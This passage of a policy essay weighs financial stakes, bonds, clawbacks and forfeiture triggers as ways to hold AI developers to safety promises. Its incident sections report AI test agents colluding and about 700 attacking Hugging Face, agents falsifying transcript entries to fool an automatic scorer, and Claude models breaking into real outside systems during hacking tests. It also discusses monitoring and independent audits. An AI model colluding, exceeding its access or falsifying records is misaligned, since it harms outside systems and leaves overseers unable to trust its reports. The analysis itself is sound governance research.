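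The proponents have several answers to false accusations. Hunters earn nothing without a conviction, and Hanson would make them pay for any harm they cause. *Extinction Bounties* adds that insurers would defend honest clients, since the insurers would have to pay the fine. Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, propose keeping courts sceptical to guard against invented evidence. These answers deal fairly well with baseless claims, which would cost a hunter money. They work less well against good forgeries, because a $10 million bounty would pay for a lot of work on convincing fake training records.

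The hardest objection to answer is that massive fines and poorly defined offences could frighten people away from safety research. Extinction Bounties agrees, and calls this perhaps the biggest concern. Yet *The Goal* says the definition of the offence should probably stay "a little fuzzy". Safety researchers sometimes train models to deceive so that they can study deception, and a court might misunderstand such work. An insurer that earns only a premium but might have to pay an enormous fine would tell its clients to avoid any work that carried that risk.

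### Paying informers without the insurance

A government could reward informers without requiring them to bring the case themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does this, paying people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. The drawback, according to *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, is that people lose nothing by sending frivolous tips, which take up the agency's time, and AI could greatly increase the number of tips.

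Even so, rewarding informers might allow other stakes to be much smaller. If informers raised the chance of proving a broken promise from 5 to 50 per cent, the stake needed to deter a shortcut worth $200 million would fall from $4 billion to $400 million.

But the reward has to outweigh what the informer stands to lose. An employee who would lose $20 million of shares by informing and thinks the case has a 50 per cent chance of success needs a reward of more than $40 million, which is 10 per cent of a $400 million forfeiture. Illinois's fine for a first violation is $1 million. A 30 per cent share of that is $300,000, and few senior researchers would give up their careers for that amount.

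### Bonuses that executives can lose

Regulators tried to solve a similar problem in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, because bankers had collected bonuses on loans and trades that later collapsed. Many banks now have to defer bonuses, which means they pay part of the amount awarded over several years and can cancel the unpaid part if misconduct or large losses come to light. Clawback goes further by recovering money already paid, but this is much harder than cancelling a payment because the banker may have spent the money.

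British rules that took effect in 2016 made the most senior bankers wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonuses. Banks also had to be able to claw bonuses back for seven years, or ten in some cases. In October 2025, regulators shortened the longest deferral to four years, partly to make British banks more competitive. Competition between countries could weaken rules for AI executives in the same way.

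Deferring the bonus would reduce the incentive for the executive who gains $5 million by skipping a test, but would not remove it. If the company deferred the whole bonus and cancelled it when an auditor proved the breach, the executive's expected loss would be half of $6 million, counting the fall in the shares. That $3 million is still less than the gain, so the company would need to put earlier bonuses at risk as well. If the executive had $10 million of deferred pay from several years, the expected loss would be $5.5 million, which is more than the gain. However, a newly hired executive has no earlier bonuses to lose, and a rival company may offer to replace whatever a longer-serving one would forfeit by leaving.

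Someone also has to be willing to take away the money at stake. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years. Its board took back large sums from two former senior executives, including another $75 million in April 2017, but only after the scandal became public and Congress questioned the chief executive.

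American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover bonuses they paid executives on the basis of wrong accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. This applies to Alphabet and to any other AI developer that lists its shares there. But the rule applies only when a company corrects its accounts, so it doesn't require a company to recover the bonus of an executive who releases a dangerous model and reports the revenue accurately.

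Accounting clawbacks have also led managers to replace one way of making profits look better with another. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American firms that adopted clawbacks voluntarily, in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*. Managers can bend the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their debts. They can also change what the firm does, for example by cutting research to save money this year. Only the first is likely to lead to a correction and so to a clawback. After adopting clawbacks, firms did less of the first and more of the second, and total manipulation didn't fall. Their profitability and share prices improved for about three years, then the gains reversed.

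The second kind of manipulation may be worse for shareholders, since cutting useful research does real damage while an optimistic estimate mainly misleads people. The same shift could happen at an AI company. If executives lose their bonuses when a model fails a listed test for helping with biological weapons, they will make sure it passes that test, and may move staff to it from work on unlisted dangers.

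It is hard to find an AI developer that ties pay to the safety of its models in this way. Microsoft comes closest. After Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems, the company said in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses. The policy covers the security of Microsoft's products in general, and leaders risk a smaller bonus but don't have to return one already paid.

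### Exclusion from research grants

The most valuable thing a university scientist can stake may be the right to apply for grants. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research puts that right at risk. It targets experiments that could make a germ more infectious or deadly, with serious consequences for society. A scientist who breaks the order's terms can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials can treat the scientist's violation as the university's own, so the university may lose its grants too.

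Extending the stake to the university gives it a strong reason to supervise, but also a reason to forbid any work that comes close to breaking the rules. A biology department with $100 million a year in federal grants could lose $500 million over five years because of one laboratory, and it gains very little from any single experiment.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy, but they began applying it before they had settled which research it covered. By July, well within that period, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had suspended dozens of studies of pathogens, including work on tuberculosis. Suspending existing grants is milder than the five-year exclusion, but scientists can't respond to a threat by being careful unless they know which experiments count as careless.

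The same stake would have little effect on the leading AI developers, because they pay for their research with revenue and investors' money. It would mostly affect universities and non-profits, which do a lot of the independent research on AI safety. A ban would therefore remove people who check the developers' claims.

### Paying only for verified work

Donors worry that researchers will describe ordinary work as safety research to attract money. One proposal would hold donations in escrow and release them only when a laboratory proved how it had used its computing power. Sensors on the chips would confirm the laboratory's records, an automated auditor would check the models inside sealed hardware, and payments would stop within milliseconds if either detected a violation.

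The big AI developers could ignore the escrow because they fund their own safety work, and philanthropic money for AI safety mostly goes to particular projects at universities and non-profits. Chip records might prove that a group used a million hours of computing on a safety experiment, but they can't show whether the experiment was worth doing. And a small non-profit can't pay salaries with money in escrow, so the scheme would favour groups that are already rich.

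In simpler versions, the funder pays in instalments or holds back the last one until the work is finished. The incentives depend heavily on how the funder defines "finished". Suppose a group will receive its final $300,000 only if its method for detecting deceptive models works, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it does. A group that reports honestly can expect $90,000 on average, while one that is willing to exaggerate can expect nearly the whole $300,000 unless somebody checks. A group that reports that its method doesn't work loses the money, even though the finding is important because a developer might otherwise have relied on the method.

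Evidence from psychology suggests that many negative results can disappear when publication depends on positive ones. Some journals accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44 per cent of these studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary studies. Selective reporting needn't explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when acceptance is guaranteed. A funder could similarly make the last payment depend on whether the group did the experiment it had promised and published the data, whatever the result.

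*Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (Hanson, 1993) argues that ordinary prizes either require the funder to foresee which achievements will be valuable or give judges enough freedom to hide their biases. Hanson prefers prizes for answering a question, which would pay for negative results directly. *Could gambling save science?* (Hanson, 1995) develops a related idea in which scientists formally "stake their reputation" by betting on research questions.

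For example, a funder could subsidize a market on whether a method for detecting deception will work when an independent team repeats the test. If most people are confident that it will, a contract that pays $1 for failure might cost 30 cents. A researcher who discovers a flaw can buy 100,000 of these contracts for $30,000 and make a profit of $70,000 if the method fails. The researcher who proposed the method can bet on it too, and build a public record of being right or wrong.

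Financial markets have already rewarded people for finding flaws in research. According to *Bounty hunters for science* (2024), short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, helped to expose doctored images in well-known Alzheimer's research. But a researcher who can bet against a result may repeat the test badly, or keep a flaw secret until the bet is in place, so whoever judges the result should have no money on it.

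### What OpenAI's departing staff stood to lose

The clearest case of an AI company making individuals stake something on their conduct concerned criticism of the company rather than careful development. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which was worth millions of dollars for some.

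The company also pressured people by giving some of them seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI told him he couldn't take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so this could have left him with valuable shares he couldn't sell.

After journalists revealed the terms, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested otherwise, since he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company then wrote to former staff, promising not to cancel their equity and releasing them from the agreements, except those in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

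OpenAI never took the equity, but the threat may still have worked, since most departing employees did sign. A stake that works perfectly is never forfeited, because people do what its terms require. OpenAI wrote the terms, held the equity and had wide discretion over when to cancel it. It made criticism the trigger for cancellation, so the stake protected the company's reputation.

The people bound by these agreements included some of those who knew the most about the company's safety work. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-head of the team on long-term risks, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June 2024, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of racing recklessly, but their only specific complaint was about Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*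 suggests that the agreements may explain why the group gave so few specifics. The group may also have had nothing worse to report, and outsiders can't tell which. One of the group's organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign when he left, expecting to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

A company could use the same equity to encourage disclosure. Its contracts could cancel the shares of an executive who hid a failed safety test, and guarantee the shares of anyone who reported one. An outside trustee would need to hold the shares and judge the cases, since executives are unlikely to enforce such a clause against themselves.

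Staff who speak up can still lose their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job.

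Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*), which a company has good reasons to keep secret. But the researchers say the dismissals have made colleagues more afraid to raise concerns. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure what they may share will say less than the company allows.

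California law probably wouldn't have protected them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the law covers employees who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety organizations probably shouldn't be protected. A legislature that disagreed could protect disclosures to a short list of approved assessors bound by the same duty of secrecy as government inspectors. Staff would then know whom they could tell without risking their jobs and shares.

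## Who decides that a stake is lost, and on what evidence?

Whoever rules on a stake can make two mistakes. They can let a developer that broke its promise keep the money, or they can take it from one that kept its promise. The second mistake is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because a developer has less reason to behave well if it may lose the stake anyway. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise loses the stake, B, with probability q, and one that keeps its promise loses it with probability f. If breaking the promise saves G, the developer will keep it when

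B × (q − f) ≥ G

Suppose a developer can save $200 million by being careless. If the judge catches 80 per cent of careless developers and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of careful ones, a stake of about $253 million is enough to cancel out that saving. If the rule is so vague that the judge condemns 60 per cent of careless developers and 40 per cent of careful ones, the stake has to be $1 billion. A careful developer would then lose $400 million on average, and would be better off staying out of the scheme if it could.

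### Five kinds of trigger

AI Frontiers compares three triggers for its catastrophe bonds: a court's award of damages, a measurable event, and losses across the AI industry. A safety bond could also depend on a broken procedure, such as a missed test, or leave the decision to software. Nobody has run an AI bond, so the times below are rough guesses.

| Trigger | Time to forfeiture | What it may miss | Whom it may punish wrongly | How someone could manipulate it |
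|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Years | Harm that victims can't trace to a model | Few developers, after a trial and appeal | Settle before the court rules |
| Measurable event | Days or weeks | Disasters just outside the definition | Developers whose incident did little harm | Write a narrow definition |
| Industry-wide losses | Months | Failures too small to move the total | Careful developers, when a rival fails | Dispute which losses AI caused |
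| Broken procedure | Weeks or months | Breaches missing from the company's records | Developers that made a harmless paperwork error | Do the required test badly |
| Software | Seconds to days | Anything a computer can't check | Operators who had an honest accident | Feed it false data |

If a developer loses its stake only when a court rules against it, settling could almost completely defeat the rule. A developer facing a $50 million lawsuit and the loss of a $20 billion bond could offer the victims $500 million to drop the case. To prevent this, the bond's terms would have to count large settlements as judgments or let a regulator continue the case after the victims settle.

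Using measurable events to decide is faster, but can give badly wrong results in borderline cases. Payouts from the pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 depended on figures such as the number of deaths and how far a disease had spread. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing for it because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for the coronavirus in late April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

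An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments over whose model did the damage, but AI Frontiers points out that it also spreads the cost of one company's failure across the others. If five developers share a $20 billion stake equally, one of them might be able to save $200 million by taking a shortcut that makes a disaster 2 percentage points likelier. The shortcut adds only $80 million to that developer's expected loss, which is 2 per cent of its $4 billion share, so it takes the shortcut.

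AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers. A measurable technical failure would move the money into escrow immediately, and a court would later decide whether to pay it out. This would stop the developer from spending the money during a long trial. But at the 5-point rate used earlier, keeping a $20 billion bond in escrow for three extra years would cost the developer $3 billion, even if the court then cleared it.

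### Forfeiture by software

Automatic forfeiture already works on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers keep without a central authority. On Ethereum and similar systems, validators, the operators who approve new entries, must first deposit some of the system's currency. If a validator breaks certain rules, the software takes some or all of the deposit, a penalty called slashing.

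The standard offence is double-signing, in which a validator approves two conflicting versions of the record. This could help somebody spend the same money twice. Every approval carries the validator's digital signature, so two conflicting approvals are complete proof of the offence. Any computer can check them in moments, and it doesn't matter whether the validator meant to cheat or anybody lost money. The software also controls the deposit, so nobody has to collect it.

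In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) contrast double-signing with censorship, in which validators leave out someone's transactions. A missing transaction is weak evidence of censorship, since a slow network might also explain it. Users have to discuss what happened, often on social media, and agree on a response, which takes much longer. But an operator who sets up a backup machine with the same key may double-sign by accident, and the software will take the deposit anyway.

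Deb and colleagues show how a briber could get validators to attack a blockchain that has no slashing, even though a successful attack would make the currency worthless, which some people think is enough to deter attackers. The briber promises each validator slightly more than the normal reward if the attack fails, and a tiny sum if it succeeds. After a successful attack, honest validators' coins are worthless too, so refusing the bribe gains them nothing. Every validator does better by accepting, and the briber may end up paying almost nothing. With slashing, only the attackers lose their deposits. An attack needs validators with a third of the total stake, so attacking Ethereum, which had $33 billion staked in June 2023, would have cost about $11 billion. An industry-wide trigger for AI has the same weakness as a currency without slashing, because careful and careless developers lose together.

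### A simulation of stakes and audits

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, apply slashing to a market for AI-generated images. Their system divides each image's revenue among the people who supplied the training data, models and prompts. Outside operators do the computing for a fee and could cheat by skipping some of the work. Each therefore puts up a stake, and the system checks a random sample of jobs.

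In a typical case in their model, a job that pays $1 costs 60 cents to do honestly, and cheating saves 80 per cent of that, or 48 cents. With a 10 per cent chance of a check, a cheat has a 1 in 10 chance of losing both the fee and the stake. Leaving reputation aside, the stake must be more than

0.48 / 0.10 − 1 = 3.8 times the fee

Costs and savings vary from job to job, so Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations for each setting and calculated the share in which cheating would be unprofitable, which they call the safety probability. At a 10 per cent audit rate, it rose from about 15 per cent with a stake of 3 times the fee to about 96 per cent with a stake of 7 times the fee. At audit rates below 5 per cent, it stayed under 99 per cent even with a stake of 15 times the fee.

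They also simulated 100 operators who learned by trial and error over 500 rounds. With stakes and a 10 per cent audit rate, 89 per cent ended up honest. Adding a reputation score that affected later earnings increased this to 96 per cent, about as much as raising the audit rate to 14 per cent would have.

These results support the general logic of stakes, but the 96 per cent figure does not measure how safe an AI model is. The simulation also assumes that every check reveals the truth, which is reasonable for a computing job that somebody can repeat and compare, but much less reasonable for disputed harm. If a regulator examined 10 per cent of a developer's safety decisions and could prove a fifth of the breaches it looked at, the effective checking rate would be 2 per cent, well below the level at which large stakes stopped being enough.

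Honest operators in the simulation never lose their stake by mistake, so a bigger stake doesn't hurt them, but it would give a careful AI developer more to lose from a wrong verdict. An operator who cheats also saves at most the cost of one job, whereas a developer that cheats to release a model first might win a whole market.

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes a scheme for AI agents that do paid work. An agent's score on reliability tests would cap how much it could have at risk, and the agent would pay a penalty for breaking a contract. The scheme covers only contracts whose terms a machine can verify, so Baxi leaves out open-ended creative work and exploratory research. The question of whether a safeguard is good enough would also fall outside the scheme.

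Software could enforce some narrow promises by AI developers. For example, a developer could promise to register a digital fingerprint of its test results before each release, and forfeit money automatically if it missed the deadline. The fingerprint would show whether the developer had changed the file afterwards, but not whether it had reported the results honestly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

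Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how much the outcome can depend on the trigger, even when the facts are the same. On 8 July, OpenAI began a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores.

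Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done.

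The investigators' agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable evidence. The agents believed an automatic scorer would read their records, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The agents whose reasoning they read were trying to fool the scorer, not a human investigator, but a court or regulator would face the same false entries. Whoever rules on a stake would need records that the AI system under investigation can't change.

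### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic investigated the incidents itself and concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

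Anthropic had also given a different explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

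Here is how each trigger would probably have treated the two companies by early December 2026:

| Trigger | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | No. California sued in November | No reported judgment |
| A model enters an outsider's systems without permission | Yes | Yes, four times |
| $1 billion in property damage | No sign of losses on that scale | No sign of losses on that scale |
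| Industry-wide losses | No, unless the threshold was very low | No, unless the threshold was very low |
| Broken procedure | Perhaps, if OpenAI had promised to keep the agents isolated | Perhaps, if Anthropic had promised to keep its tests offline |
| Software | Only with a separate monitor on the network | Only with a separate monitor on the network |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years more.

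Of these triggers, only unauthorised entry clearly settles both cases. It also makes the argument over Anthropic's letter irrelevant, which seems right, since the developer is responsible for both the model and the test. If the trigger had been misaligned behaviour, Anthropic would have kept its stake if judged by its letter, but lost it if judged by its September assessment. With billions of dollars at risk, it would have had a strong reason to stand by the letter.

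However, the entry trigger would treat a model that briefly entered one machine the same as hundreds of agents in a coordinated attack, so the bond's terms would need to vary the amount forfeited with the seriousness of the incident. The trigger would also have penalized Anthropic for incidents it had disclosed itself, and such penalties would give developers a reason not to report incidents.

Judging how serious an incident was takes time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. It should also ask whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer could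 therefore forfeit a small, fixed sum from its bond once investigators confirm unauthorised entry, and a larger sum if they later find that it was careless.

### What the company lets the judge see

An outside judge of an AI company usually knows only what the company has chosen to reveal. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions hadn't changed during the company's checks.

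METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judge with only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and even METR couldn't check whether Anthropic had left anything out of the internal version.

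*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much better access this time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

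Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

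Suppose a developer had to forfeit $1 billion if its AI progress sped up by a factor of 2 without extra safeguards in place. A judge would have to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A plausible crossing may be a good reason to take precautions, but it is a poor basis for confiscating $1 billion.

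Better access would reduce some of this uncertainty. From 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November review. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but readers could not weigh the missing evidence. A judge deciding whether to take a company's money would need the legal power to demand documents, and the company would need to see the evidence against it, perhaps in a closed hearing.

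Some of the uncertainty would remain even if companies disclosed every document. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing safety claims before the science can support it. If so, a bond on whether a model is safe would have a high f as well as a low q, but a bond on whether the company ran a particular test could work much sooner.

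### Judges who depend on the company

Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they judge also chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with the researchers' own. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the researchers found that 59 per cent did.

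The researchers then changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories polluted less. A government could copy all of this for AI, but repeating the tests would be the hardest part. Although an engineer can measure a chimney again in an afternoon, repeating tests on a frontier model requires scarce experts and the company's cooperation.

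METR doesn't take payment from the companies for these assessments, which removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the conflict rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, so METR could lose the chance to make another assessment if its verdict is harsh.

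There is some evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But no money depended on that review. If a METR finding could cost Anthropic $1 billion, the company would have far more reason to limit what METR saw, and friendships between the two staffs would matter more. Evaluators who are good at learning from voluntary access may therefore be the wrong people to decide whether a stake is forfeited. They could instead testify before a separate tribunal.

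### When the holder wants the money

A judge can also be too harsh, especially one who gains from a forfeiture. In *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson (1983) studied businesses that give each other "hostages", things of value that secure a promise. Suppose a supplier builds a factory to serve one customer, and the customer makes its promise to buy believable by putting up money that the supplier can keep if the customer cancels. If keeping the money is worth more to the supplier than continuing to trade, the supplier may provoke a cancellation, for example by delivering poor goods.

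An AI regulator could do something similar by reading a vague safety rule as strictly as possible. If it costs $100 million a year to run and can keep a developer's $400 million bond, one forfeiture would cover its costs for four years.

Williamson recommends choosing a hostage that its owner values more than the holder does. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one as the hostage, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. Delaying a developer's next model fits this advice well, since the developer may lose billions in revenue and the regulator receives none of it.

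Money is harder to handle, because it is worth as much to the regulator as to the developer. A neutral custodian, such as a bank acting as trustee, can stop the regulator from spending the bond before a final ruling. The law can also send forfeited money to somebody other than the regulator or the developer. Blockchains usually destroy forfeited money, which removes the temptation to seize it but leaves victims with nothing. Deb and colleagues would therefore use it to compensate victims. For AI, a court could pay any victims first and send the rest to the national treasury. Officials would have little to gain from a forfeiture, since even $20 billion is about 0.3 per cent of annual US federal spending.

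Officials could still threaten forfeiture to extract favours. Dickens and colleagues warned of this danger with workers' bonds, and the American government's blacklisting of Anthropic makes it more than theoretical. Williamson also described exchanges in which both sides give hostages. The government could give one by promising to pay the developer's legal costs and lost earnings if a tribunal overturned a forfeiture. If the government had wrongly held a $400 million bond for two years, the lost earnings would be $40 million, at 5 percentage points a year.

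The developer also needs a right of appeal, ideally to judges the regulator doesn't appoint. An appeal needn't weaken deterrence. Suppose the first tribunal takes the stakes of 80 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. If carelessness saves a developer $200 million, deterring it requires a stake of about $286 million, and a careful developer loses $29 million on average. Now add an appeal that reverses 80 per cent of the wrong forfeitures and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones. Then 72 per cent of careless developers and 2 per cent of careful ones lose their stakes. The gap is still 70 points, so the same stake is enough, but a careful developer's average loss falls to about $6 million.

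## Do stakes lead developers to hide failures or avoid looking for them?

Suppose a developer has posted a $1 billion bond, and its staff discover a failure that would cost it the whole bond but that nobody outside the company knows about. If outsiders discover 20 per cent of hidden failures, hiding this one costs the developer $200 million on average, while reporting it costs $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money will hide it.

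If a developer would lose a $1 billion bond for hiding a failure, and the chance of discovery is 20%, it would report the failure only if doing so cost less than $200 million. The authority could charge more for a reported failure if it also punished concealment more heavily. If reporting costs $500 million, the penalty for hiding the failure has to exceed $2.5 billion. If reporting costs the whole $1 billion, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion, most of which would have to come from somewhere other than the bond. Existing fines add little, since California's maximum of $1 million raises the average cost of hiding a serious incident by only $200,000.

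### Ways to avoid bad news

A developer can also arrange to have nothing to report. Imagine a test that costs $50 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous flaw, which the developer would then have to report at a cost of $200 million. Testing costs the developer $70 million on average. If it doesn't test, the flaw may still be there, but perhaps outsiders would discover it only 5 per cent of the time. The expected loss from the $1 billion bond is then $5 million, so the developer saves $65 million by staying ignorant. (A developer that expected the flaw to bring lawsuits or drive away customers would have more reason to look.)

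A developer can also run a test that probably won't find anything and still truthfully say that it tested the model. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, a test with 10 attempts will reveal the ability about 10 per cent of the time, and one with 300 attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

Which of these a developer is most tempted to do depends on the trigger:

| What costs the developer its stake | Most tempting response | Example |
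|---|---|---|
| An incident that its own staff see first | Conceal it | Record a model's escape from a test as a software fault |
| A dangerous ability that a test reveals | Don't test | Put off a biology test until after release |
| A poor score on a published test | Choose easier cases | Train the model on similar questions |
| A missed procedure | Do it badly | Run the required test with 10 attempts |
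| Harm that outsiders can see | Dispute the cause | Keep few records of what the model did |

Of the triggers in the table, only visible harm gives a developer a direct financial reason to test thoroughly, because finding a flaw before it causes harm may save the stake. Even then, thorough testing produces documents that a court could later use against the company. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

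### The pressure on Anthropic's tests

The closest evidence from AI concerns Anthropic's former promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company hadn't deposited any money, but a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would have required it to slow down or stop.

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders thought a model had a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

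Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, though he felt the pressure himself. He was well placed to see what happened, but he wasn't neutral. He had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and one of his main arguments was that the old one did harm.

It is also hard to say what would have counted as an unreasonable judgment, because Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. When the evidence fits either answer, a company can choose the one that costs it less without anyone lying.

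The size of the penalty seems to have mattered. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it could do without stopping its main business. Karnofsky felt the pressure over the higher thresholds, where admitting the same uncertainty might have stopped that business. One company's experience doesn't prove much, but it is what the reporting calculation predicts.

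In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the change, Williams and Freund of GovAI agree that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They add that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

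But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits in a report that the risk is high and justifies the release anyway, it won't face the outcry that breaking a promise to pause would have caused. They were less worried about this than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The new system also depends heavily on Anthropic's own word, since the company grades itself and decides what to redact.

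If a company loses less by finding danger, it probably has less reason either to hide the danger or to do anything about it.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

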